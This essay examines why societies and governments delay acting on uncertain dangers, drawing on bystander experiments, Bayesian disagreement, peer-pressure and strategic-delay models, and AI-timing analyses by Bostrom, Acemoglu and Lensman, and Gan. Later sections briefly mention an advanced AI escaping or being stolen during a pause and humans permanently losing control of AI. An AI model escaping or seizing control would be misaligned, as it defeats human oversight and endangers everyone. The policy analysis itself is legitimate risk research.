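Some dangers can be addressed without common knowledge. A country that can protect itself alone doesn't need to know what its neighbor believes, and a central authority can order everyone to act whether or not they trust each other.

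### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on how people respond to an ambiguous danger. They asked students to fill out questionnaires in a room, then piped in smoke through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 percent did. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. According to a psychology textbook hosted by CNM, a community college in New Mexico, someone reported the smoke in only three of these groups, even after it had filled the room.

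At least one student reported the smoke in 38 percent of the groups of three. If being with others made no difference, and each student had a 75 percent chance of reporting it, that figure would have been about 98 percent.

Psychologists call the usual explanation pluralistic ignorance. Each person hides their worry while checking how the others are reacting, so everyone sees calm faces. Grace (2021), discussing the experiment, distinguishes two versions of this idea. In one, people suspect a fire but don't want to look frightened. In the other, which Latané and Darley preferred, the calm of the others convinces people that the smoke is harmless. Those who stayed in the room reportedly said afterwards that they hadn't thought the smoke came from a fire.

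The remedy depends on which explanation is right. People who are too embarrassed to leave need to know that leaving is acceptable, while people who have mistaken smoke for steam need better evidence of fire.

Later research supports the general effect but suggests it is smaller than this experiment implies. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of other people reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect, and by less when the situation was dangerous. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places, in which someone stepped in about 90 percent of the time. Someone was most likely to step in when the most bystanders were present.

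People have to interpret smoke from a vent, as they do a worrying test result, so the smoke experiment is more relevant to ambiguous dangers than to obvious ones such as a street fight. It is weak evidence about governments, which have months or years to compare information.

### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, used the smoke experiment in a 2017 essay to criticize people who were putting off work on AGI safety until AGI seemed closer. He argued that because most fire alarms are false, an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who might sit through the smoke will leave when they hear an alarm. Yudkowsky concluded that an alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge that it is socially safe to react.

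Yudkowsky then argued that AGI would have no fire alarm before it existed, because people could dispute every earlier sign. For example, after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been easier to automate than people thought. People could not rely on experts to raise the alarm either, because experts tend to judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard their own work feels. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before the brothers achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that nobody could sustain a nuclear chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

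If Yudkowsky is right, people who are waiting for everyone to agree will still be waiting when it is too late. His essay offers a test for anyone who feels too uncertain to act. The test is to imagine that you and everyone else on Earth think AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and that everyone agrees on the right policy at that probability. If you would then feel much more ready to support the policy, your hesitation was not really about when AGI will arrive.

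This test is a good way to find out why you are hesitating, but it doesn't show that you are wrong to hesitate. In the pesticide example, a country has good reason to care what its neighbor believes, because a ban by one country achieves nothing. The test is a stronger argument against delay when people are putting off something they could usefully do alone, such as research.

#### Do fire alarms work this way?

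Grace doubts that fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for someone to tell them what to do, then quickly obeyed a person in a vest.

Grace suggests several other ways a fire alarm may help. It wakes people and makes an unbearable noise. It gives them something to point to besides their own judgment, so they can go and look for a fire without seeming nervous. In schools and dormitories, leaving is also a rule, and someone will be angry with those who break it. Someone wrote that rule long before any fire, when being cautious wasn't embarrassing.

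Grace also thinks that groups usually respond to danger in small steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another gets up to check, and concern grows or fades as they learn more. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. A few scientists who worried about early experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) raised enough concern to prompt a conference on the risks, although other scientists opposed them until the end. Concern about the ozone layer also began with small groups. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them, and bans on the responsible chemicals followed.

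These cases show that people can act without an alarm, but not that they usually act in time. During the Covid-19 pandemic, which Grace also discusses, concern rose and fell, and people never came close to general agreement. They could still make individual decisions, such as whether to stay at home, but the lack of agreement seriously hindered decisions that countries had to make together.

#### Has the prediction held up?

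*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an entry in an online guide to AI safety, lists achievements that people once proposed as signs that AGI was near, including playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test (in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation), creating art and driving cars. AI has now done all of these, and none led to wide agreement that AGI was imminent. Some people thought the release of ChatGPT in 2022 was partly an alarm, because it made the public aware of what AI could do and was followed by much more attention to AI safety.

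Yudkowsky's narrow prediction has been right so far. ChatGPT's release was very public, but people drew opposite conclusions from it. In 2025, the experts cited in the California report still disagreed by decades about how soon AI might cause severe harm.

Yudkowsky's prediction was easy to get right because he required a sign that nobody could dispute, and people dispute almost everything. The broader suggestion that most people would stay passive without such a sign looks weaker. Legislators have written bills on advanced AI and companies have published safety plans, even though experts still disagree about when AGI will arrive. This is closer to the gradual process that Grace describes, though nobody yet knows whether it is fast enough.

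To work as an alarm, an event would have to be so public that everyone knew others had noticed it, early enough to leave time to respond, and of a kind whose meaning people had agreed on beforehand. People had not agreed on what a release like ChatGPT's would mean. They agree on what a fire alarm means only because people invented fire alarms, made rules about them and practised leaving the building.

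Governments could build an alarm for AI in the same way, by naming a test result in advance and stating what they will do if a system produces it. They would then have to agree on whether a system had produced that result, but not on when AGI will arrive. The threshold might be badly set, just as a smoke detector can be too sensitive, but it would remove much of the argument about when to act.

### Why more data may not end a disagreement

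Agreeing in advance on what a result means matters even for people who reason perfectly. In the standard theory, two people who start with different opinions and see the same stream of evidence will eventually agree, provided neither ruled out the truth at the start. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that they can keep disagreeing if they are even slightly unsure how to interpret the evidence.

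Suppose Ann and Ben see the results of an endless series of safety tests on a technology. At the start, Ann thinks the probability that the technology is dangerous is 2/3, and Ben thinks it is 1/3. Ann is almost certain that the tests are right about 70 percent of the time, and Ben is almost certain that they are right about 75 percent of the time. Each also allows a tiny chance that the tests are unreliable and could produce any proportion of warnings.

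If 70 percent of the tests produce warnings, Ann sees what she expected from a dangerous technology and becomes almost certain that it is dangerous. Ben expected either 75 percent or 25 percent. With enough tests, he can no longer attribute the difference to chance, so he concludes that the tests don't work and returns to his original 1/3. If 75 percent produce warnings, Ben becomes convinced and Ann returns to her original 2/3. If 60 percent do, both dismiss the tests and keep their original opinions. Whatever the result, they end up at least 1/3 apart, or very nearly.

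Ann and Ben each expect from the start to learn the truth and expect the other to miss it. They come to agree perfectly about how many of the next thousand tests will produce warnings, and disagree only about whether the technology is dangerous, which is what a government needs to know.

Extra evidence can weaken a case. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss inspectors looking for traces of a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at three sites would probably look like proof. But if the inspectors found residue in every building in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

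How much disagreement remains depends on how likely people think it is that the evidence behaves very differently from what they expect. If that probability falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution (the bell curve), slight uncertainty about the evidence leaves only slight disagreement in the end. If it falls off slowly, the disagreement can remain large. The result also describes opinions after unlimited evidence. When the uncertainty is small, people's opinions stay close together for a long time before they separate, and a real decision may fall within that period.

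Still, if a government waits for everyone to accept the evidence, better data may not be enough to bring that about. If Ann and Ben had agreed before the tests that a warning rate of 70 percent or more would count as danger, they could have acted on the result even though one of them still doubted it.

### Why societies respond late and then suddenly

Yudkowsky expected open concern about AGI to stay muted until very near the end, while Grace expected it to build gradually. *Slow Response of Societies to New Problems* (Scheffer, Westley and Brock, 2003) describes a model in which either can happen, depending on how much people dislike standing out.

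In the model, each person either pushes for action on a problem or stays passive. They consider how much they would gain by pushing for action, and how uncomfortable it would be to differ from everyone else. Let A be the average attitude, which is −1 if everyone is passive and +1 if everyone is active. Public opinion settles where

A = tanh((u + 2kA)/σ).

Here u is the perceived benefit of being active, which rises with the seriousness of the problem, k is the strength of peer pressure, and σ measures how much people differ. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps A between −1 and +1. A appears on both sides because people's attitudes depend on the attitudes of those around them.

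If peer pressure is weak (2k < σ), concern rises smoothly as the problem gets worse. If it is strong (2k > σ), the same problem can have two stable outcomes, one with most people passive and the other with most people active. A society that starts passive will stay passive until the problem becomes so serious that the passive outcome disappears.

Suppose k and σ are both 1. The passive outcome then lasts until u reaches about 0.53. Just past that point, the share of people pushing for action climbs from 15 percent to 99 percent. Without peer pressure, 74 percent would have been active by then. Once active, people stay active until u falls to about −0.53. A society that was slow to restrict something may therefore also be slow to lift the restrictions once they are no longer worthwhile.

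Scheffer and colleagues expect these delays to be longest in societies where people are alike and there are no strong opinion leaders. Complex problems lengthen the delays, because people who can't judge a problem for themselves rely more on what others think. Problems that arise at the same time also compete for attention. Even after the public recognizes a problem, regulation may take years, especially if there is no central authority or if powerful groups benefit from the way things are.

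Scheffer and colleagues' evidence for peer pressure comes largely from small experiments, such as Solomon Asch's in the 1950s, in which people matched lines by length. Participants working alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. When everyone else in the room deliberately chose the wrong line, participants chose it too in more than a third of cases. These experiments support the model's assumption about peer pressure. But Scheffer and colleagues did not fit the model to data from a real society, so the evidence does not support any particular forecast of how long a country will take to respond to a new technology.

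The model still gives good reason not to treat public calm as evidence of safety. In the example, 85 percent of people are passive just before opinion shifts, even though most would be active if they ignored each other. The danger is greatest when a harm gives little warning and cannot be reversed. For example, the problem may look minor until a lake turns murky, so public opinion is likely to shift only afterwards.

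### Manufactured doubt

Companies that profit from delay can also cause it on purpose. In 1950, large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. In December 1953, the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met in New York and sought help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to pay for research through a new industry committee. A 1969 memo from Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, contains the line "Doubt is our product". In 2006, a US federal judge ruled that the major companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

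The tobacco companies only had to make it look uncertain whether smoking was harmful, because a government that waits by default does not act while the evidence seems to fall short. Calling for more research was especially useful because it sounded responsible and gave the government a reason to wait.

Doubt about methods also makes agreement harder. Ann and Ben never came to agree because each could explain away an awkward result by deciding the tests were unreliable. A company that spreads stories about unreliable tests makes that explanation easier to believe, and later studies using the same methods persuade fewer people.

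Scheffer and colleagues add that a small group with a lot to lose usually finds it easier to organize than a large public in which each person loses a little. But governments and industries that deny a problem lose credibility if it later proves serious, as the British government did over mad cow disease. Activists who raise false alarms find it harder to get people to listen the next time.

Not all doubt from industry is dishonest. A company may have found a real flaw in a study, and people can use the tobacco comparison to avoid answering fair criticism. The tobacco case is unusually clear because the companies' own documents contradicted their public statements. Outsiders without such documents should judge the criticism on its merits, while remembering who paid for it.

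### Waiting for someone else to move

People can also delay a response when everyone is honest and nobody fears embarrassment. If each government holds some private evidence, each can gain by letting another act first and learning from what it does. The economists Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale modeled this delay in 1994. In their model, an unknown number of firms have an opportunity to invest, and the more firms that have one, the more profitable each investment is. A firm knows only about its own opportunity but can see which firms have already invested.

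As a simple example, suppose two governments have each tested a technology confidentially, and each may have found a warning. A government with a warning thinks there is an even chance that the other has one too. If both have warnings, the technology is dangerous, and a government gains 3 units by restricting it at home. If only one has a warning, it is a false alarm, and restricting the technology loses 1 unit. A government with a warning therefore gains 1 unit on average by acting at once. If it waits a year, any gain from acting will be 10 percent smaller, but it will have seen whether the other government acted.

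If the other government always acts at once on a warning, waiting is better. Half the time the other government will act, which shows that the danger is real, and following it is then worth 2.7. Waiting is therefore worth 1.35 on average, compared with 1 for acting at once. But if the other government also waits, there is nothing to learn from it, and waiting is worth only 0.9. One government could act first and the other follow, but each would rather follow.

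If both governments behave the same way, the only stable outcome is for a government with a warning to act at once about 74 percent of the time. If both have warnings and both happen to wait, each sees that the other did nothing and lowers its estimate of the chance that the other has a warning from 50 percent to about 21 percent. Restricting the technology then no longer seems worthwhile. Neither government acts, so neither learns anything more, and a dangerous technology stays unrestricted even though the two governments together have proof of the danger. This happens in about 7 percent of cases where both have warnings.

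In this outcome, the governments gain nothing from being able to watch each other. A government with a warning expects to gain 1 unit, the same as if it had acted at once without watching the other. If the two had shared their test results, it could have expected to gain 1.5 units.

In Pindyck's pollution problem, society could count on learning the damage after ten years. Here, by contrast, the information comes out only if someone acts, and the option to wait makes each government less likely to act. This effect is stronger when waiting sacrifices less of the benefit of acting. If waiting sacrificed almost none of it, the chance that two governments with warnings would both do nothing would rise to about 11 percent. If waiting a year destroyed a third or more of the benefit, both would act at once. Governments are therefore less likely to delay strategically when they recognize that a risk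 has a short horizon.

Similarly, Chamley and Gale found that when firms can respond to one another very quickly, investment may stop altogether even though it would have been profitable. Adding firms doesn't solve the problem, because each then has more others to watch and becomes less willing to invest first. Beyond a certain number, extra firms don't make information come out any faster.

### When nobody knows where the danger point is

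In the two-government example, each country's restriction protects only that country. When a restriction also protects other countries, each country has a further reason to wait, because it may benefit from the others' restrictions without imposing its own. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in experiments based on climate negotiations, published in 2012 and 2014.

In the 2012 experiment, groups of ten people could give up some of their money to prevent a catastrophe that would cost all of them. They could discuss targets and make non-binding pledges. When the players knew the exact amount needed, most groups raised enough. They also did well when they knew this amount but not how bad the catastrophe would be. When they knew only that the amount lay within a wide range, cooperation collapsed and almost every group suffered the catastrophe.

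In a simplified game, ten people each hold 20 chips worth €1 apiece, and everyone loses €20 unless the group contributes at least 150 chips. If each person contributes 15, nobody gains by holding back a chip, because they would save €1 and lose €20.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.20 to the person who contributes the chip and €2 to the whole group. Everyone would like the others to contribute, but nobody gains by contributing, so a group of self-interested players raises nothing.

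More research would help only if it narrowed the range enough. In the simplified game, a chip becomes worth contributing when the range is less than 20 chips wide, for example from 145 to 155. Even if research narrowed the range from 100 chips to 30, a selfish player would still contribute nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in the 2014 experiment. Groups nearly always crossed the threshold when uncertainty about it was large, but often avoided crossing it when the uncertainty was small.

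The players in these games had equal resources, played for small sums, and could not enforce an agreement. Real countries can sign treaties with penalties or make their trade depend on cooperation. The experiments are more useful as a warning about the limits of common knowledge. All the players knew that there was a threshold, that crossing it would be costly, and that the others knew this too, but they still failed to avoid crossing it when they did not know where it was.

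### What unaccepted evidence costs

We can add these problems to the worked example with one more number. Let s be the probability that people accept conclusive evidence, and act on it, when it arrives before the harm. If they don't, assume that the harm eventually occurs. The chance that waiting prevents the harm from a dangerous technology then falls from q to qs, and waiting has an expected cost of

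p(qsC + (1 − qs)H).

Until now, s has been 1. The table shows what happens when it is lower. Acting now still costs 1 in every case.

| Chance that people accept the evidence (s) | Average cost of waiting (long horizon) | Average cost of waiting (short horizon) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 3.37 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 3.53 |
| 86% (6/7) | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| 70% | 1.73 | 3.86 |
| 50% | 2.67 | 4.18 |
| 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

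In the long-horizon version, waiting stops being the better choice once s falls below 6/7, according to the break-even rule with qs in place of q. At s = 0.5, the average loss from waiting is 2.67, even though the evidence arrives in time in 95 percent of cases where the technology is dangerous. A low s adds more to the average loss here than in the short-horizon version, where the evidence usually comes too late anyway. The more likely the evidence is to arrive in time, the more the case for waiting depends on people accepting it.

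Research is also no longer the best way to make waiting safer. With s at 0.5 and a long horizon, doubling the speed of research would reduce the loss from waiting by only about 0.06, while raising s to 0.6 would reduce it by about 0.47.

People often accept the evidence only after a delay. In the long-horizon version, acting now becomes the better choice when the delay between conclusive evidence and its acceptance reaches about 12 years. In the United States, 14 years passed between the major studies of smoking in 1950 and the Surgeon General's report of 1964, which concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. With a 14-year delay, waiting would lead to a loss of about 1.08 units.

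A government does no worse by trying to intervene now, even if it is unlikely to win support, because if it fails it is left waiting, as it would have been anyway. With s at 0.5 and an even chance of winning support today, trying has an expected cost of about 1.83, compared with 2.67 for not trying. A government that could not win support with proof of danger may struggle to win it now, when the chance of danger is only 10 percent. But support may also be easier to win early, before many people earn their living from the technology.

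However, if a failed attempt makes the public see the government as alarmist, people may be less willing to believe the proof when it arrives. In this example, trying now would no longer be worthwhile if failure reduced s from 0.5 to below about 0.14.

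## Waiting to release a technology instead of waiting to restrain it

"Waiting for more evidence" can describe two opposite policies. In the worked example, a government that waits lets the technology spread while it looks for evidence of danger. But the phrase can also mean that nobody should release a technology until there is good evidence that it is safe.

### Who has to supply the proof

Suppose two governments face the short-horizon technology, and both put the chance of danger at 10 percent. The first will restrict it only when 95 percent sure of danger, and the second will allow it only when 95 percent sure of safety. Neither has that much evidence, so people use the technology in the first country and not in the second, even though the governments agree on the facts. The side that has to supply the proof loses as long as the evidence falls between the two thresholds.

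The default also affects what each government learns. Suppose the technology can cause harm only where people use it, while laboratory research produces evidence at the same rate everywhere. The second government can then infer less than the first from a period without evidence of danger, because nobody there is using the technology and it would see no harm even if the technology were dangerous. It needs about three years without such evidence to become 95 percent sure that the technology is safe.

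The three-year delay lowers the second government's expected loss from 3.37 units to about 1.64, because research may reveal the danger before anyone is exposed to it. But its people also go without the technology during that time, so the delay is worthwhile only if three years of use are worth less than about 1.7 units. A medicine or a cheap source of clean energy could easily be worth more.

People disagree about whether such a delay harms anyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when people now alive should want superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. One reason to want it is that it might cure their diseases. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that a government that holds up a cure harms the patients who then die, just as someone who held a gun to a surgeon's head would. Another answered that the disease kills the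 patients and the government only fails to help them. They objected that the word "harm" puts an extra burden on supporters of regulation, because people demand stronger reasons for harming someone than for failing to help.

The first commenter treated the cure's arrival as the default, and the second treated its absence as the default. The choice of default may matter for blame, but it doesn't affect a comparison of expected results, in which a death for lack of a cure counts the same as a death from a dangerous technology.

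### Why a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might turn out badly. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. People may later discover that the new technology does more harm than good, which counts as a disaster in the model. Most sectors would then want to go back to the old technology, but some would be unable to. Schools, for example, might find it impossible to get rid of AI chatbots even after learning that they harm students' education.

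Let μ be the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ its hazard rate if it is, and η the chance that a sector using the new technology gets stuck with it. A sector should switch when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)].

O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The number α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δN is the damage it does there each year after a disaster. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster happens and the sector gets stuck. The brackets contain the loss from being stuck forever, which is the old technology's output plus the damage from the new one, minus what the new one still produces.

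Each year without a disaster lowers μ, which reduces the right side, while the new technology's growing advantage increases the left side. Sectors therefore switch to it one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the two technologies start out equally good, and the old one grows at 2 percent a year. The chance of disaster starts at 20 percent, and if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. It would leave half the sectors using the new technology stuck with it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times their output. The table applies the condition to two growth rates for the new technology.

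| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector switches | after 18 years | after 9 years |
| Sectors using it after 40 years | 78% | 30% |
| Last sector switches | after 43 years | after 59 years |

The faster-growing technology is first adopted earlier but takes much longer to reach the whole economy. In the least harmful sector, the damage after a disaster would only cancel out what the technology produces, so faster growth leads to earlier adoption. In the other sectors, the damage would exceed the output, and the gap would widen as the technology became more powerful. With a 4 percent discount rate, the present value of being stuck with that net damage forever is 71 times the first year's amount if the technology grows at 2.6 percent, and 500 times if it grows at 3.8 percent. Faster growth also makes the benefits larger, but most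 of them lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years gives up only a small part of their total value.

This result usefully corrects the idea that a more promising technology always deserves a faster rollout. But it holds only if the damage grows in step with the technology's power, and the size of the effect in the example depends heavily on the growth rate being just below the discount rate. The inputs are also rough. Acemoglu and Lensman took the growth rates from a consulting firm's forecast, and got the 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

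Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one version of the example, the firm in the most harmful sector bears damage of about 2.2 times output instead of the full 5, so it switches after roughly 30 years instead of 43. A tax designed for each sector could correct this, but a government would need to know a lot about the damage in each one. A simpler policy is to bar the technology from the most harmful sectors until the risk is low enough, and let firms in the other sectors choose for themselves.

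### When holding back also holds back evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. In the slower-growing case, no sector adopts it for 18 years, yet the estimated chance of disaster still falls from 20 to about 9 percent. Delay therefore reduces output without slowing learning. They made this assumption mainly for simplicity and note that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk.

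If people could learn only from use, the estimate would still be 20 percent after 18 or even 50 years without adoption. *Technology Speed Limits*, by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, classes Acemoglu and Lensman's model as learning by waiting. It classes models by the economist Joshua Gans, and by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, as learning by doing. In learning-by-doing models, a society that holds back a technology also delays the evidence that could justify releasing it.

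Suppose releasing a technology gains 10 units if it is harmless and loses 200 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 10 percent. Full release then loses 11 units on average, so a government should not allow it without more evidence. If research alone would soon settle the question, waiting would be worth almost 9 units on average, because the government would release the technology in the nine cases out of ten where it is harmless.

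If the only way to learn whether a technology is dangerous is to use it, waiting is worth nothing, however long it lasts. But suppose the government can first allow the technology in a twentieth of the country, and the results will show for certain whether it is dangerous. If it is, the trial loses 10 units, an expected loss of 1. If it is safe, the country still gets the full 10 units, an expected gain of 9. The trial is therefore worth about 8 units, nearly as much as free research.

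This depends on the harm being proportional to use. If even a small trial of a dangerous technology could cause the full loss of 200, as releasing a contagious organism might, the trial would lose 11 units on average, the same as full release. A trial is also less informative when the harm takes years to appear, and the government may expand it while the harm is developing undetected.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

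In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, where people learn in both ways, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that it cannot take back. A regulator wants to protect the public but doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it cares about harm to others. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is at least as eager to expand, either because it ignores some of the harm or because it would capture an outsized share of the gains.

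They show that the regulator can do well with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. For example, a company might be allowed 10,000 users this year and 100,000 next year if nothing alarming turns up. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the company itself with only its own information.

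No policy can guarantee a better result, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The speed limit achieves this guarantee because the company wants to expand more than society wants it to. If it still stays below the cap, it must have a reason that society would share. It may have seen a worrying test result, or expect to learn something next year that would make it regret expanding now.

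"Worst case" has a narrower meaning here than in the maximin rule. The regulator prepares for the worst case only in what the company might know and want. It still assigns a probability to danger and weighs expected gains against expected losses, so the policy doesn't lead to a ban on everything that might go wrong.

A second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A regulator might threaten a heavy tax on expansion but have no reason to collect it once the company has expanded. A company that foresees this can ignore the threat. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later.

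The result holds only if the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce a hard limit on it. It also doesn't cover a company that is less eager than society to release a technology, such as one that withholds a useful invention to protect an older product, because a limit can't make the company release it sooner.

### When people now alive should want superintelligence

Delay can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo's results still hold if a dangerous technology may become safe over time, but how long to wait then depends on how quickly safety improves and what people lose while they wait.

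Bostrom compares the benefits and risks of launching superintelligence, counting only the interests of people already alive, who have about 40 years left to live on average. He assumes that a successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years, and that a failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of failure was below 97 percent.

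Safety research makes it worth considering a later launch. Let p₀ be the risk of failure today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The delay that maximizes life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In other words, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), however high it was at the start. Beyond that point, another year of safety work would save fewer years of life than people would lose by dying before the launch.

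The table gives some of Bostrom's results, with the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile in the last column.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Launch once risk is down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
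| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

People have little reason to delay releasing a technology if progress in reducing its risk is slow, and they don't have to wait long if progress is fast. But delays are longest when the risk starts out very high and falls slowly.

When safety improves quickly, the best delay barely depends on the model's other assumptions. With an initial risk of 50 percent that halves every year, it stays between three and four years whether Bostrom applies no discount to the future, discounts it at 3 percent a year, or also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good. If the same risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best delay is zero without discounting, 29 years with it, and zero again if life after the launch is also twice as good. A single figure from the model is therefore not a reliable guide for anyone who expects slow progress.

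#### Why the pause should often be late and short

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary. Before the most advanced system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, the system is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that.

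If today's risk is 20 percent, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for about nine months once the system exists and then launch it. At 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people could also speed up development, they should do so and still pause before launch, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At 20 percent, they would do best to build the system at once and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than if they had neither hurried nor paused.

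This result depends on the early burst of safety progress, and Bostrom assumes the size of that burst instead of measuring it. The model also assumes that the finished system is harmless until launch, but a system could escape or be stolen during the pause. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes generally more dangerous once such systems exist, which makes the best pauses shorter.

Bostrom warns that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, because real pauses can backfire. People may pause too early, see no benefit, and refuse to pause again when it would help more. Development may move to less careful countries, or a temporary ban may become permanent. Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

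#### The objection about future generations

Many of the paper's critics object that it counts only people now alive. Its model gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. One commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled the whole species on a slim chance of immortality. The commenter also complained that the paper often states conclusions outright without the condition they depend on, such as the claim that superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette.

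Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this viewpoint, all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more complex view and is worth working out separately. Some of his earlier papers did the same for the opposite viewpoint, which counts everyone who might ever live. He added that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. He said the 97 percent figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not how much risk is acceptable.

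Studying one part of ethics at a time is reasonable, but the best delay is much longer if people care even moderately about future generations. Another commenter reran the basic model for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for those who come later. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay lowers the risk at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years. The delay grew by at least four years in every case the commenter checked.

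#### Would the launch date ever arrive?

The same commenter also objected that repeating the calculation could postpone the launch forever. Suppose the optimal delay under the model is three years. A year later, a new set of people is alive, and if they also have 40 years left on average, the optimal delay may again be three years.

In the basic model, people would keep postponing the launch only if each year's expected safety progress didn't happen and they still expected it the next year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. After a year, the risk is 45 percent and the best delay is 8.4 years, so the planned date stays the same.

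In a footnote, Bostrom discusses a related danger, that release could be postponed indefinitely. People often put off an unpleasant step each time it comes due, like a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water. Even without this inconsistency, the people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, with a personal interest in waiting a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

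### How much safety a delay buys

Bostrom treats the speed of safety progress as given. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. In Gan's model, an AI company's computing power doubles every six months, and the company divides it among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and doing safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of every later system.

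The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, it takes another 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The chance of catastrophe along the way, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI, is 75 percent.

The regulator promises that the hazard rate of catastrophe will never exceed about 5 percent a month and that no stage of development will come more than a year late, since a rival might otherwise take the lead. One way to keep both promises is for the company to first spend a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follow its original development plan a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so the plan needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the company can use the rest for safety research.

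The table compares this policy with full speed and with a cheaper version. Productivity is relative to the level Gan fitted to the scenario.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | 0% |
| Learn for 12 months, then use all spare computing power for safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| Same policy | 1 | 2% | 13% |
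| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare computing power with customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The 8 percent in the second row was calculated with less productive research than the 75 percent for full speed, so the comparison understates the benefit of learning first. Customers also fare worse than the 13 percent loss suggests, because they receive nothing until development ends after 30 months.

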